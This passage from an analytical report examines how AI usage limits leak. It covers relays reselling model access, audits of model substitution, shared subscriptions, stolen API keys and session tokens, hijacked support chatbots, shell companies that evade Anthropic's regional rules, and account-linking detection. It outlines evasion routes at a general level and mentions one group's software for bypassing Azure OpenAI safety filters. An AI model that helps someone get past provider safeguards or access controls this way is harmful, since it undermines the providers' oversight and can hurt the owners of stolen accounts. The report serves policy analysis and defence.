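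At 5 cents per dollar, supplying $3,333 of real use would cost the relay about $167, or $103 more than the customer paid. The relay might have accounts that cost even less than a fully used subscription, such as ones bought with stolen cards. It might sell the logs, or expect most customers to leave much of their credit unused. It might also deliver something other than Claude, or close before customers have spent their balances. A listing is only evidence of what someone offered, so it can't show which of these applies.

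### What customers actually receive

The best-known test of relays is an audit by Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. Of the 17 relays they found, they chose three that were popular and offered a wide range of models. Between September and December 2025 they tested eight models at each, for a total of 24 endpoints (combinations of relay and model). They identified models mainly by fingerprinting, which meant sending each endpoint a fixed set of questions and finding the closest match in a database of answers from known models. In a trial on endpoints whose real model they knew, the method was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged 3% of the endpoints that served the model they advertised.

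Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched the wrong model, but not all of the mismatches look like attempts to save money.

| What the endpoint matched | Endpoints |
|---|---|
| A small open-weight model from a different company | 4 |
| An older or non-reasoning model from the same company | 3 |
| A newer or larger model from the same company | 4 |

Four customers in that table would have received a newer or larger model than they ordered, perhaps because the relay had it available. The four endpoints in the top row matter most for estimating leakage, because their requests apparently never reached the company named on the product. One of these endpoints was sold as a DeepSeek model. The other three were among the 18 sold as OpenAI or Google models, so about one in six of those 18 seems to have sent requests to another company's model.

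Even the three are uncertain. Two relays' versions of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in the autumn of 2025, most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Yet their accuracy on a mathematics competition, AIME 2025, was only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can score about as well as the original on standard tests, but that's hard to believe here, since another small model they ran on AIME 2025 scored 3%. A stronger model missing from their database, or GPT-5 with altered instructions, would fit the scores better. A separate statistical test did find that the two relays' answers differed from the official GPT-5's, so something had changed, even if it wasn't a switch to GLM-4-9B.

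In the audit's most quoted result, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of the questions on a medical licensing benchmark correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37% through the relays. Qian cites this as evidence of model swapping, but the model passed the fingerprint test at all three relays. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the relays were running the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced, which would make it cheaper to run. If so, these requests reached Google and count as leakage, although they used less computing power than the customer expected.

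The three relays also agreed with the official answers on almost the same share of the medical questions, between 49.57% and 49.65%. The reason can't be determined from the audit, but the relays may have bought access from the same wholesale supplier or used the same gateway with the same default settings.

Wu and colleagues published a newer test in November 2026, covering 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Ten charged less than the official price, and ten charged the same or more. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and several cheaper models usually missed. They asked each question five times through each relay and compared the results with newly collected answers from the official version.

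Seven of the ten cheap services gave noticeably different results from the official version of at least one model, compared with two of the ten other services. With so few services tested, this gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.07). The worst service answered 41% of the Opus questions correctly, while the official model answered all of them correctly. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, six services differed again, while others had started or stopped differing, so a single test is a poor guide to what a relay will deliver the following month.

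Like the CISPA audit, this one can't prove which model answered. Added instructions can make the real model score lower, and in an early trial Opus's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 when the researchers removed an instruction about refusals. The test can also miss substitutions, and in simulations it detected only 4% of cases where a cheaper OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, supplied a quarter of the answers sold as Astra. The sample leaves out relays without an English interface, which probably excludes most of the Chinese market. The paper doesn't name the 20 relays, so some may be authorised aggregators.

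Wu and colleagues also found signs of inflated token counts. For the same question, OpenAI's API counted 36 input tokens, while three of the relays reported more than 4,400. Another relay added about 59,500 tokens to a typical request for Opus. The extra tokens may come from hidden instructions that the relay attaches to each request, or the relay may be reporting a false number. The researchers could check their balance at one of the relays with a large surplus, and that relay had charged them for the extra tokens.

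### Sold use and leaked use

A relay's sales are a poor measure of how much use escapes a provider's limits, because the relay may send some requests to other models or overcount tokens. If a relay bills S tokens, a share r of its requests reaches the provider, and the relay bills c tokens for each token the provider processes, the leaked use is roughly S × r ÷ c. For example, a relay that billed 100 million tokens, sent a fifth of its requests to another model and overcounted by 25% would leak about 64 million tokens. Nobody has measured r or c for the market as a whole. The audits count endpoints and services, but not the traffic each one carries.

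Relays would probably substitute other models more often during a throttle. Real access would become scarcer and more expensive, and customers would still struggle to tell which model they were getting, so a relay that had run short of accounts would have a strong reason to send requests to a different model under the old name. Relay sales could then hold steady, or even grow, while less and less of the traffic reached the throttled model.

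Whether those diverted requests count as leakage depends on what the throttle is for. If it is meant to restrict one dangerous model, it has still worked when a relay defrauds a customer by secretly sending the request to a small open-weight model. If it is meant to reduce all AI inference, the request is leakage because it still runs, just on a different computer.

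## Shared subscriptions, stolen keys and unprotected chatbots

Most customers don't use their full allowance, so users can evade a limit by using someone else's account instead of opening a new one. Some account owners share or sell what is left over. Thieves take it with stolen credentials, and a company that puts an AI chatbot on its website may give it away by accident.

### Splitting a flat-price plan

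Sharing a subscription can be profitable because a flat price can buy far more usage than the same money buys at pay-per-token rates. The LessWrong relay user estimates that a $200 Claude plan provides $4,000 worth of tokens. If so, a subscriber who needs only a quarter of them could sell the remaining $3,000 worth for $300, at 10% of list price, which would cover the subscription and leave a $100 profit.

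Some subscribers were already selling access to their logins in 2025 to help pay for premium plans, according to a PC Mag report that APH Networks reposted under the title *Anthropic*. Qian describes a more organised version, in which a reseller splits one $200 plan among several customers and gives each an hourly token quota.

Until August 2025, the limit on a Claude subscription reset every five hours. A week contains 33 full five-hour periods. Someone who works during two of them a day, five days a week, uses ten, so three such people working at different hours could share one subscription without using up each other's allowance. One person could also leave Claude running day and night. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that one user "consumed tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". If that means dollars at API prices, the user received at least 100 times what they paid.

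On 28 July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits that it estimated would apply to less than 5% of subscribers. In an email to subscribers, *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, it gave account sharing, reselling and nonstop use as the reasons. Two limits took effect on 28 August, one for overall use and one for Opus 4, then the company's most advanced model (TechBriefly, *Anthropic's Claude Code gets usage limits*, 2025). Many developers objected that Anthropic was punishing a larger group for the actions of a few (VentureBeat, *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul*).

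People can still share a plan under a weekly limit, but the limit caps their combined use. If it were equal to 12 five-hour periods of use, three people who had each been using ten a week would get only four each. Sharing seems to have remained worthwhile, though, because Qian listed divided plans among the resellers' usual methods in 2026, well after the weekly limits began.

Anthropic's estimate that fewer than 5% of subscribers would have reached the weekly limit also implies a supply of unused allowance, since all the others would have had some left over. The estimate is a share of subscribers, not of usage, so it doesn't show how much the limits reduced total use.

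### How keys and logins leak

Developers sometimes leave an API key in a program and then publish the code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. GitHub tries to block secrets before they become public, but its filter misses the keys of newer companies more often. GitGuardian also found that code written with Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the usual rate.

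GitGuardian sells software that finds leaked secrets, so it benefits from reporting a large number. Its count covers AI services in general, and a leaked key may have expired or belong to an account with little quota. But some leaks are clearly serious. Krebs on Security reported in July 2025 that an employee of the US government's DOGE office had leaked an API key for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In May 2026 it reported that a contractor for the US cybersecurity agency had published the keys to several AWS accounts. A thief can use a cloud account's keys to run inference if the account's permissions allow it.

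Another source is infected computers, where malware called an infostealer copies saved passwords, API keys and session tokens, the small files that keep a user logged in to a website. Anyone who loads a valid session token into another browser may be able to enter the account without the password or two-factor code.

Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* (2026) examined a free sample of data that criminals released in August 2026, taken from 5,871 infected computers. It found 561 Anthropic session tokens on 404 of the computers, and 164 of the tokens had not yet expired. It also found 24 working API keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter, about one for every 245 computers.

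Okta concludes that most of the infected computers held AI-related session tokens. That seems to depend on counting Google logins, which were on 71% of the machines. Those logins also give access to Gmail and every other Google service. Anthropic's tokens were on 7%. An unexpired token may fail if the company has noticed the theft and ended the session. Still, Okta calls this a relatively small sample, and criminals sell new batches of stolen data by weekly or monthly subscription.

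### From theft to resale

The trade is several years old. In July 2024, the security company eSentire found criminals selling the credentials of about 400 generative AI accounts a day, mostly taken from infected corporate computers. One market offered API keys for GPT-4 and Claude from $15 each, according to Dark Reading's *Criminal Hackers Add GenAI Credentials to Underground Markets* (2024). *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes programs that sellers now supply to check whether a stolen token still works. A relay can add a working key to its pool just as it adds a purchased account.

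In July 2024 Microsoft discovered that one such group was using its customers' API keys to produce illicit content with its Azure OpenAI service. It sued ten defendants that December after finding that they had collected the keys from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. In February 2025 it named four of them, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam (The Hacker News' *Microsoft Exposes LLMjacking Cybercriminals Behind Azure AI Abuse Scheme* (2025)).

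Microsoft alleges that the group resold its access and used software to bypass the service's safety filters, according to Malpedia's profile *Storm-2139*. In its amended complaint, Microsoft also accuses one defendant of running a similar service on what appeared to be stolen Google keys. A customer of such a business could therefore switch to another company's models without changing supplier.

Thieves can also use AI models without credentials if a company leaves a server open to the internet. For *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) set up decoy servers that appeared to offer unprotected AI models. They recorded 35,000 attack sessions from December 2025 to January 2026, an average of 972 a day. Computers linked to a reseller typically tested a server two to eight hours after public scans had found it. The reseller offered models from more than 30 providers at 40–60% below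 official prices.

The number of attacks is a poor measure of how much inference the attackers stole, because by late January 60% of the traffic came from a different campaign, which seemed to be looking for a way into companies' files and databases. Most of the targets were models that companies ran on their own machines, according to SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in ‘Operation Bizarre Bazaar’*. An AI provider's per-account cap wouldn't affect those machines.

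The losses can be large. Kirk reports that in April 2026 a software architect received a $25,000 bill for AI use he had never authorised, and another organisation's bill reached nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud. Okta describes an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits through one stolen API key. These are probably extreme cases, and nobody seems to have published an average. Relays usually charge 10–30% of list price, so a thief might sell $1 million of stolen use for $100,000 to $300,000.

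A bill can grow quickly. In *Urgent*, a discussion on Google's forum for AI developers, a customer complained of a $4,897 charge on a project that normally cost $3 a month. According to a reply, a single key had sent 1.65 million requests at 75 a second, which would take about six hours. Nobody has publicly verified these claims, and the cause may not have been theft.

### Chatbots that answer anything

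A company with a customer-support chatbot usually pays for the model behind it through one account. If the chatbot will also write software or do homework, visitors can use the company's quota without an account or a key of their own.

The best-known case is Pepper, the support chatbot of the American restaurant chain Chipotle. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that in June 2026 a developer went viral for turning Pepper into a coding assistant and showing others how to do the same with other chatbots. The project's makers adapted an open-source coding tool to use Pepper as its default model, according to the project description quoted in *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026). They then began looking at the chatbots of other retailers, including Home Depot and IKEA. Chipotle first called the reports misinformation and later fixed the problem, according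 to *This AI coding tool runs on burritos*, a weak source.

Pepper did not run on Claude or GPT, so programmers who used it were not getting around those models' limits. Many support chatbots presumably run on cheap models and give short answers, which makes them a poor substitute for a coding subscription. These chatbots could still weaken a throttle on all inference.

Vectoral reports that relays also send customers' requests through support chatbots that lack strict guardrails, a method it calls "open inference". Cohen and Fogel also list sales and support chatbots without logins or rate limits among the attackers' targets. Neither source gives a figure for how much use relays get this way. Matt Lenhard, who wrote Vectoral's investigation, suspects that abuse will move towards companies' own AI products as Anthropic and others introduce identity checks. This is plausible, since people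 can often use a chatbot on a public website without identifying themselves.

### Borrowed quota under a throttle

These routes create no new quota. If an account has a quota of q and its owner uses u, at most q − u is left for anyone else. Lowering q cuts this leftover by a larger percentage than it cuts the quota. The table shows what would remain of a monthly quota of 100 units.

| Owner's own use | Left over before the throttle | After a 50% cut | After an 80% cut |
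|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| 25 | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Halving the quota would remove two-thirds of what the second owner could share and all of what the third could. Unlike farming, borrowing therefore cannot raise total use above the new quota multiplied by the number of existing accounts.

That ceiling may still be high, since most subscribers used far less than the heavy users whom Anthropic's weekly limits targeted. Even after a deep cut, light users would have plenty of unused allowance to lend, and heavy users would offer more for it than they do now. Somebody who uses a tenth of a $20 plan has little reason to look for a buyer today, but during a throttle, friends and colleagues might ask to borrow the login, and relays might advertise for it.

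A tight cap would make the theft of API keys harder to hide. At present, the owner of a busy API account may not notice a thief until the bill arrives. Under the cap, the thief's requests would use up an allowance that the owner also needs, and the owner's software would start to fail within hours or even minutes. Most owners would then look for the cause and cancel the key. The theft of a subscription login might still go unnoticed, because it doesn't increase the bill and the owner might blame the throttle for the missing allowance.

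Thieves would do best with accounts that nobody watches. If the throttle gave every account the same quota, a stolen key to a forgotten project that costs $3 a month would be very valuable. Capping each account at a fraction of its own recent use would make that key almost worthless, and would also reduce how much light subscribers could lend. But it would hurt honest customers whose needs had just grown, such as a hospital that started using AI during the emergency.

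A smaller quota also makes sabotage easier. Vectoral describes "denial of wallet" attacks, in which someone floods a service with requests purely to run up its bill. If a throttle cut the victim's quota by 80%, the attacker could exhaust it with a fifth as many requests. A company with an open chatbot would be especially exposed, because the attacker wouldn't need to steal a key. The company might require visitors to log in, limit each visitor's use, or close the chatbot until the throttle ends. Any of these measures would also shut out people using the chatbot for free coding help.

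### Securing the credentials

A spending limit is the simplest remedy for a stolen API key. OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers let customers set one, but it helps little unless it stops requests promptly. After reading Vectoral's investigation, Willison called on providers to offer stricter limits, because he wants his own AI apps to stop working as soon as they reach a sum he has chosen. With a hard limit of $10, the $3-a-month project on Google's forum could not have run up a $4,897 bill. In an emergency, a provider could impose such a limit itself, slightly above each key's recent spending, without waiting for millions of customers to act.

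Another remedy is to make credentials expire. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* calls static API keys the currency of the grey market, because they work until someone cancels them. It recommends that software use a client ID and a secret to obtain temporary tokens instead. A token leaked in public code would then soon stop working. But the software still has to store the secret, and a thief who finds it can request new tokens. Web logins have a similar weakness. Okta found that most stolen tokens of one common type expired within an hour, but malware can also steal the longer-lived tokens that renew them.

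Customers can also restrict a key to known network addresses, so that a copy doesn't work elsewhere. This works better for a company whose software always runs on the same servers than for a programmer who works from home and cafés. Similarly, browsers are beginning to tie session tokens to a particular device. Chrome added support on Windows in March 2026, but each website also has to adopt the system, and Okta says this is still at an early stage. Google tried to protect browser data with encryption in 2024, but malware developers quickly found ways around it.

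Cloud Security Alliance's *Token sprawl in the age of AI* recommends authorising in advance the automatic cancellation of leaked keys when the evidence of exposure is strong. On the first day of a throttle, a provider could cancel every key it had found in public code. This would break some honest customers' software until they replaced their keys, which may be why providers would hesitate to do it in ordinary times.

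None of these measures does much to stop sharing, because the account owner cooperates with the buyer. Someone who rents out half of a Claude subscription will approve the buyer's device or pass on a new login code when the old one expires. A lower quota still limits how much that owner can sell.

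## Getting around regional restrictions and moving between providers

Anthropic doesn't serve China or Russia, so to use Claude, people there have to pose as customers from somewhere else or buy access from someone who does. Customers in supported countries who reach a limit can more easily switch to another provider or model. Switching is usually legal, takes minutes and is open to far more people, so it probably matters more for an emergency throttle than regional evasion does.

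### Who may use Claude

Anthropic's regional rule originally covered only where people used the model. Its terms for Google Cloud customers (Anthropic, 2024) restricted those customers and their users to the countries and regions it supported. A Chinese company could still set up a subsidiary in Singapore and buy Claude there. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cites the Financial Times on the growing number of such subsidiaries. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies subject to control from an unsupported region, wherever they operate.

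The current Supported Regions Policy took effect on 12 November 2026. It contains three tests, and a customer has to pass all of them. The Lebanese broadcaster Al-Manar describes the tests in a report credited to the Russian state outlet RT.

| Test | Who fails it |
|---|---|
| Location | Anyone physically in an unsupported region, including the staff of an otherwise eligible company |
| Registration | Organisations incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever their staff work |
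| Control | Organisations registered elsewhere that people or companies from an unsupported region majority-own or control |

The tests apply to Anthropic's own apps, its API, and Claude models bought through cloud platforms and authorised resellers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* extend the regional policy to a business customer's own users. Its *Usage Policy* also forbids customers from passing access to anyone the regional policy excludes.

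News outlets disagreed about whether this was new. *Anthropic закрыла доступ к Claude для бизнеса, связанного с Россией*, from the Russian state outlet Vesti.ru, called it a full ban and said that Russian businesses could previously keep using Claude by moving their teams or formally changing jurisdiction. the-geek.ru called it a clarification of rules from 2025, citing an explanation Anthropic published on 8 October. Anthropic's 2025 announcement supports the-geek.ru's account, because it already applied to companies regardless of where they operated. A Russian company that re-registered abroad after that announcement was still breaking the rule. Al-Manar adds that Rozetked, a Russian technology site, found the same provisions in the version of 12 May 2026.

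Anthropic may have changed its enforcement of the regional policy more than the policy itself. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and needs to stop earning revenue from customers who break that policy.

The reports also differ on how much foreign ownership disqualifies a company. Kommersant describes a majority threshold, while Vesti.ru mentions ownership or control without giving a threshold. Anthropic's 2025 wording excludes companies controlled from an unsupported region, and gives more than 50% ownership as an example. A majority stake is therefore enough to exclude a company but isn't necessary. A Chinese parent that owned 45% of a Singapore company and appointed its board would presumably control it. The rule also counts indirect ownership. If a Chinese company owns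 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of a third firm, it controls both, even though it has a claim to only 36% of the third firm's profits.

The 2025 announcement gave only companies as an example of majority owners, but accounts of the 2026 policy include individuals. According to the-geek.ru, a Russian citizen who lives in a supported country and works for an independent local company may use Claude. It is less clear whether a Russian in Berlin may use it if he owns the company he works for. Vesti.ru describes the barred owners by citizenship, but the-geek.ru describes them as people from unsupported regions, which could mean where they live.

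OpenAI also restricts access by location. Its products are unavailable in China, according to *US AI Giant Anthropic Bars Chinese-owned Entities*, an AFP report carried by International Business Times. But Anthropic claims to be the only major AI developer that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies registered outside China, according to The Insider's *FT*, which summarizes a July 2026 Financial Times investigation. If Anthropic is right, a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary can openly buy access to OpenAI's models but not to Claude.

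An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times in 2025 that the ownership rule would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". This is one of the few indications of how much Chinese-controlled companies were buying. The figure presumably covers only customers whose ownership Anthropic knew or could estimate, so hidden use would be additional.

### What the provider can see

The location checks all rely on indirect evidence of where a customer is. Anthropic requires a phone number from a supported location, according to its *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*, and its payment guidance tells customers to make sure that a card's billing address matches the card's country of origin. It can also see the network address a request comes from. A VPN changes the apparent network address, and the suppliers who serve account farmers also sell phone codes and foreign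 cards. Some software reveals more about a user's location. The Insider reports that Anthropic has used Claude Code to look for users in China, partly by checking the time zone on their devices.

A VPN may work for months before the provider reacts. On 2 October 2026, users in Hong Kong began reporting that they had suddenly lost accounts they had used through VPNs for months, according to Astera's *Anthropic усилила контроль доступа к Claude через VPN*. These are users' own reports, and accounts that survived are less likely to appear in them. An emergency throttle might last only days or weeks, so if a provider usually takes months to find such accounts, most of them would still be working when the throttle ended.

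Location checks also exclude people who have done nothing to evade them. Anthropic offers its services in Ukraine, except in Crimea and four partly occupied regions. The Ukrainian news site Izvestia Kiev reports that this cut off people in the city of Zaporizhzhia, which Ukraine controls, on mobile and home connections. Zoom and the games company Electronic Arts had earlier based restrictions on the same regional boundaries, which are presumably much easier to apply than a moving front.

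A passport is a poor test of location, because a Chinese citizen in Paris can be eligible for Claude and a French citizen in Shanghai can't. Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in April 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes one user who passed a review with a Chinese passport but later lost access, and another who passed on 31 October, faced a second review on 12 November and then lost the account. Other people kept their access after showing Chinese passports. These mixed results would make sense if the passport prompted a closer look at other evidence, but users' anecdotes can't rule out that the reviews were simply inconsistent.

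The US export-control directive of June 2026 concerned people's nationality rather than their region, and Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to check nationality.

### Subsidiaries and shell companies

Businesses can evade the location checks without disguising the account. Staff at Ant, a large Chinese financial technology company, used corporate Claude accounts through an internal network connected to its Singapore subsidiary, according to The Insider's summary. Other companies bought API access for a Singapore entity through Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and let employees in mainland China reach it through the company network. In an arrangement like this, the provider sees a Singapore customer with a Singapore address, even though the staff fail the location test and the owner fails the control test.

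ByteDance, which owns TikTok, doesn't provide Claude to its staff. According to the same report, in 2026 it began reimbursing engineers for personal subscriptions, which they used through VPNs. The control test doesn't help much here, because each account appears to belong to a private individual. People familiar with these arrangements told the Financial Times that they break Anthropic's terms but neither American nor Chinese law, so the companies probably risk little more than losing their accounts. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* reports that Anthropic is moving to shut these routes.

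Resellers have started to set up their own companies. The main account is The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, published on 2 October 2026. According to DT Next, which relays it through the South Korean newspaper Chosun, resellers create shell companies (legal entities with little or no business) in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States. These companies sign enterprise agreements with Anthropic or AWS, and the paperwork is hard to trace because it happens outside China.

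One contract can replace many farmed accounts. An API customer on Anthropic's highest standard tier can spend $200,000 a month, which buys as many tokens as 50 of the $200 subscriptions would provide if each yielded $4,000 worth. An enterprise agreement may allow more. But the shell company has to pay for those tokens, and a reseller that paid list price and charged customers 10% of it would lose 90 cents on every dollar of tokens. Shell companies therefore make most sense for customers who will pay nearly full price for a reliable supply, or for resellers who have large discounts, have collected cloud credits or don't intend to pay the bill.

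The published figures for the size of this market are weak. The Information reports, citing a single occupant, that six of about 30 tenants in one Beijing office building sell access to Claude and other American models. DT Next repeats the number without the attribution and adds a third-hand estimate that tens of thousands of such businesses exist nationwide. 안 (2026), in *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, a column about The Information's report, gives a resale price of 10% of list, which agrees with Qian. Even a good count of resellers wouldn't show how much inference they sell, since a reseller may be anything from a large business to a student with three accounts.

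According to The Insider, Anthropic has accused Alibaba of creating 25,000 fake accounts and sending Claude nearly 29 million requests between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 26 requests per account per day, which many ordinary programmers would exceed. Unless the requests were unusually long, a moderate per-account cap might hardly affect such an operation, but an aggregate cap would.

### Russia

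Russia has never been on Anthropic's list of supported countries. Some Russians use Claude through a VPN and a foreign payment method. Others buy access from domestic resellers who accept roubles, so they don't need a foreign card. Relays that accept yuan do the same for Chinese customers. It's unclear how much the Russian resellers sell.

Astera reports that many Russian users lost their accounts in May 2026, which experts attributed to stricter fraud controls and regional enforcement. CNews' *Мы запрещаем вам все* describes another wave of bans in October. Neither gives a total, and Anthropic had published none by 12 November, according to EconoTimes. Bans like these may push people towards resellers, because somebody who has lost one paid subscription has a good reason to let a reseller bear the risk of losing the next. Regional enforcement could then reduce the number of Russians with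 their own accounts much more than it reduces total Russian use.

The registration test affects Russian companies more directly. Employees of a company registered in Russia can't use Claude for company work, even from a supported country. If the owners register a new company in a third country, it can pass the registration test, and its staff may pass the location test too. Only the control test can then block the company, and that test works only if Anthropic, or the cloud company that sells the access, finds out who the owners are.

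Russian buyers add to demand as Chinese buyers do, and their resellers may depend on the same foreign accounts. If a throttle lowered those accounts' quotas, resellers in both countries might have to compete for replacements. An estimate of leakage based on the accounts would already include Russian customers' usage, so adding it separately would count it twice.

### One model, several sellers

Customers can buy the same Claude model from Anthropic, from the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, through an aggregator such as OpenRouter, or as part of a coding tool. Each seller has its own accounts and sets its own quotas. A customer with accounts at several sellers can therefore use much more than any one quota allows without deceiving any of them.

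Suppose a software company uses its full quota of 100 units of Claude a day from Anthropic and has an unused quota of 100 at each of three clouds. If Anthropic halves its quota, the company can move the other 50 units to one of the clouds and lose nothing. If all four sellers halve their quotas, the company still has 200 units available, twice what it needs. Equal cuts by all four sellers limit the company only when they exceed 75%. A cap on combined use would work better, but the sellers would have to recognise that their four customers are the same company.

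Capping each account at half its recent use would avoid this problem without matching customers across accounts, because the three unused cloud accounts have no recent use and would get nothing. But it would also disable the backup of every company that had prepared for an outage at its usual supplier, and a reseller that had kept all four accounts busy before the throttle would still have half its recent use on each.

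Few customers have four accounts ready. A company that has never used Claude on Amazon's cloud has to open an account, possibly ask for a higher quota, and adapt its software. Large companies with existing cloud contracts could probably do this sooner than a freelancer with one subscription. The customers who would lose the most usage under a throttle may therefore be among the quickest to switch providers.

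Cloud companies can also move a request between countries. AWS's *Regional availability by models* distinguishes between running a model in one AWS region, within a wider geography such as Europe, and anywhere in the world. "Region" here means the location of the data centre, whereas Anthropic's regional policy concerns the customer. If a government throttled only the data centres on its own territory, a customer using the global option might have its requests served abroad automatically. A customer whose contract or national law ties its data to one region couldn't benefit from this.

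Coding tools often buy access to several models and resell it as part of a subscription. Chang and Hsiao report in *Anthropic bans Chinese-controlled entities from accessing Claude models* that ByteDance's Singapore-based coding tool, Trae, removed Claude immediately after Anthropic introduced its ownership rule. The rule was aimed at Trae's owner, but it affected every Trae user who had chosen Claude, including people who could have bought it themselves. They could buy Claude from another seller or choose a different model in Trae, so only those who did neither reduced their AI use.

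### Switching to another model

When a provider refuses a request because the customer has reached a limit, gateway software can automatically convert the request into the format another company's model accepts and send it there. The customer's software resends the whole conversation at every turn, so the new model receives everything it needs to continue, though the second company has to process it all from scratch the first time.

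Switching to another provider's model may give worse results, at least initially. Developers write instructions and tests around one model's behavior, and another may use tools differently or fail at a step the first handled reliably. A person asking for help with an email would hardly notice the change, but a bank that had spent months checking one model for a particular job might prefer to wait rather than switch. The easiest work to move is therefore the kind where mistakes do little harm or a person reads every answer anyway.

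The June 2026 directive interrupted access to two advanced models for nearly three weeks. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026). In the meantime, customers could use Anthropic's other models or those of its competitors. There don't seem to be any public figures on where they went, though such figures would be the best available evidence of how demand moves when a model disappears.

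China is a longer-running but less clear example. AFP reported in 2025 that the absence of OpenAI's products had encouraged the growth of models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who has worked in China for 15 years, expected Anthropic's ownership rule to have a modest commercial effect, partly because affected companies were already choosing Chinese technology. But many engineers evidently still wanted Claude. Osawa wrote in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* (2026) that Claude had "quietly flourished" in China among big technology companies and startups that circumvented the rules.

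These engineers accept unreliable relays and the risk of a ban even though they could legally use a Chinese model. This suggests that the substitutes aren't good enough for some programming work, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Relays discount Claude so heavily that it may cost about as much as a domestic model, and customers who want Claude's answers as training data have no use for another model's. More importantly, someone who prefers Claude when they can get it may still accept a worse model during a throttle, when the alternative would often be to stop working.

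### Models without an account

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Customers who lost access to a closed model could therefore switch to an open-weight model roughly as capable as the best closed models of four months earlier. The four-month gap is an average, so it may be larger on some tasks, and the continued demand for Claude in China suggests that programming may be one of them.

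The effect of a throttle would depend on how users run such a model. Most would go to a company that hosts it and charges by the token. That company sets quotas for its accounts, and a government could order it to reduce them. Because many companies can host the same weights, the order would have to reach all of them, including those abroad. A larger user could rent servers and run its own copy. The cloud company would then count hours of computing time, not tokens, and might not know which model was running.

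Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware needs no account, so there is no quota to lower. The developer also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. In November 2026 Willison wrote about running one such model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, on his laptop. It has about 27 billion weights, which take up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each. People commonly compress them to about four bits each, and the resulting 13.5 gigabytes fit in the memory of a good laptop.

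Epoch's four-month estimate, however, describes the strongest open-weight models, which are usually much larger than this and need servers with several specialised chips. A laptop is also fairly slow for one person, and a company that normally sends thousands of requests a minute would need a data centre. In the first days of a throttle, how much work could move to open-weight models would depend mainly on how many suitable chips were idle or available to rent. People who already had the hardware and a downloaded model could switch immediately, but most users of commercial AI services have neither.

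## How providers detect and ban linked accounts

A per-account cap would be much harder to evade if the provider knew which accounts were run by the same operator. The provider could then make twenty such accounts share one quota, or close them all at once. But farmed accounts have different names, email addresses and phone numbers, so the provider has to look for traits that the operator didn't mean them to share.

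### From shared traits to clusters

Engineers treat finding linked accounts as a clustering problem, which means grouping accounts by their similarities. Suppose accounts A and B pay with the same card, and B and C always connect from the same network address. A and C have nothing directly in common, but a program that follows the links will put all three in one group. An operator with thousands of accounts therefore has to be careful all the time, because one reused card can connect two otherwise separate pools of accounts.

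| Shared trait | Why an account pool may show it | Innocent people who show it too |
|---|---|---|
| Payment method | One operator pays for many accounts | Companies and families with one card |
| Network address | Many accounts connect through the same servers | Offices, universities, customers of one mobile network |
| Device traits | One machine, or copies of one setup, runs many accounts | Staff with identical company laptops |
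| Timing | Software spreads requests over the pool day and night | Students with the same deadline, companies with overnight jobs |
| Near-identical prompts | One customer's template arrives from many accounts | Users of the same coding tool, which adds the same instructions for everyone |
| Sudden changes of place or device | Several buyers use one login | Travellers, people who switch on a VPN |

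False links are a serious problem when a provider has many accounts. Ten million accounts form about 50 trillion possible pairs. A test that wrongly linked only one pair in a million would create 50 million false links, giving each account an average of ten. If those links fell at random, they would connect nearly all the accounts into one group.

A provider therefore has to discount common traits and look for combinations of rare ones. If two traits are independent and each matches in one out of a thousand pairs of unrelated accounts, both will match in only one pair out of a million. But traits aren't independent in an office, where sixty colleagues may share an address, a company card, a laptop model and working hours. An ordinary firm can thus look more closely linked than a carefully run account farm.

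Some signals come from how people use an account. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published advice on detecting large-scale copying of American AI models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) recommends watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for single accounts with as much traffic as a large company. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the advisory also lists nonstop use as a sign.

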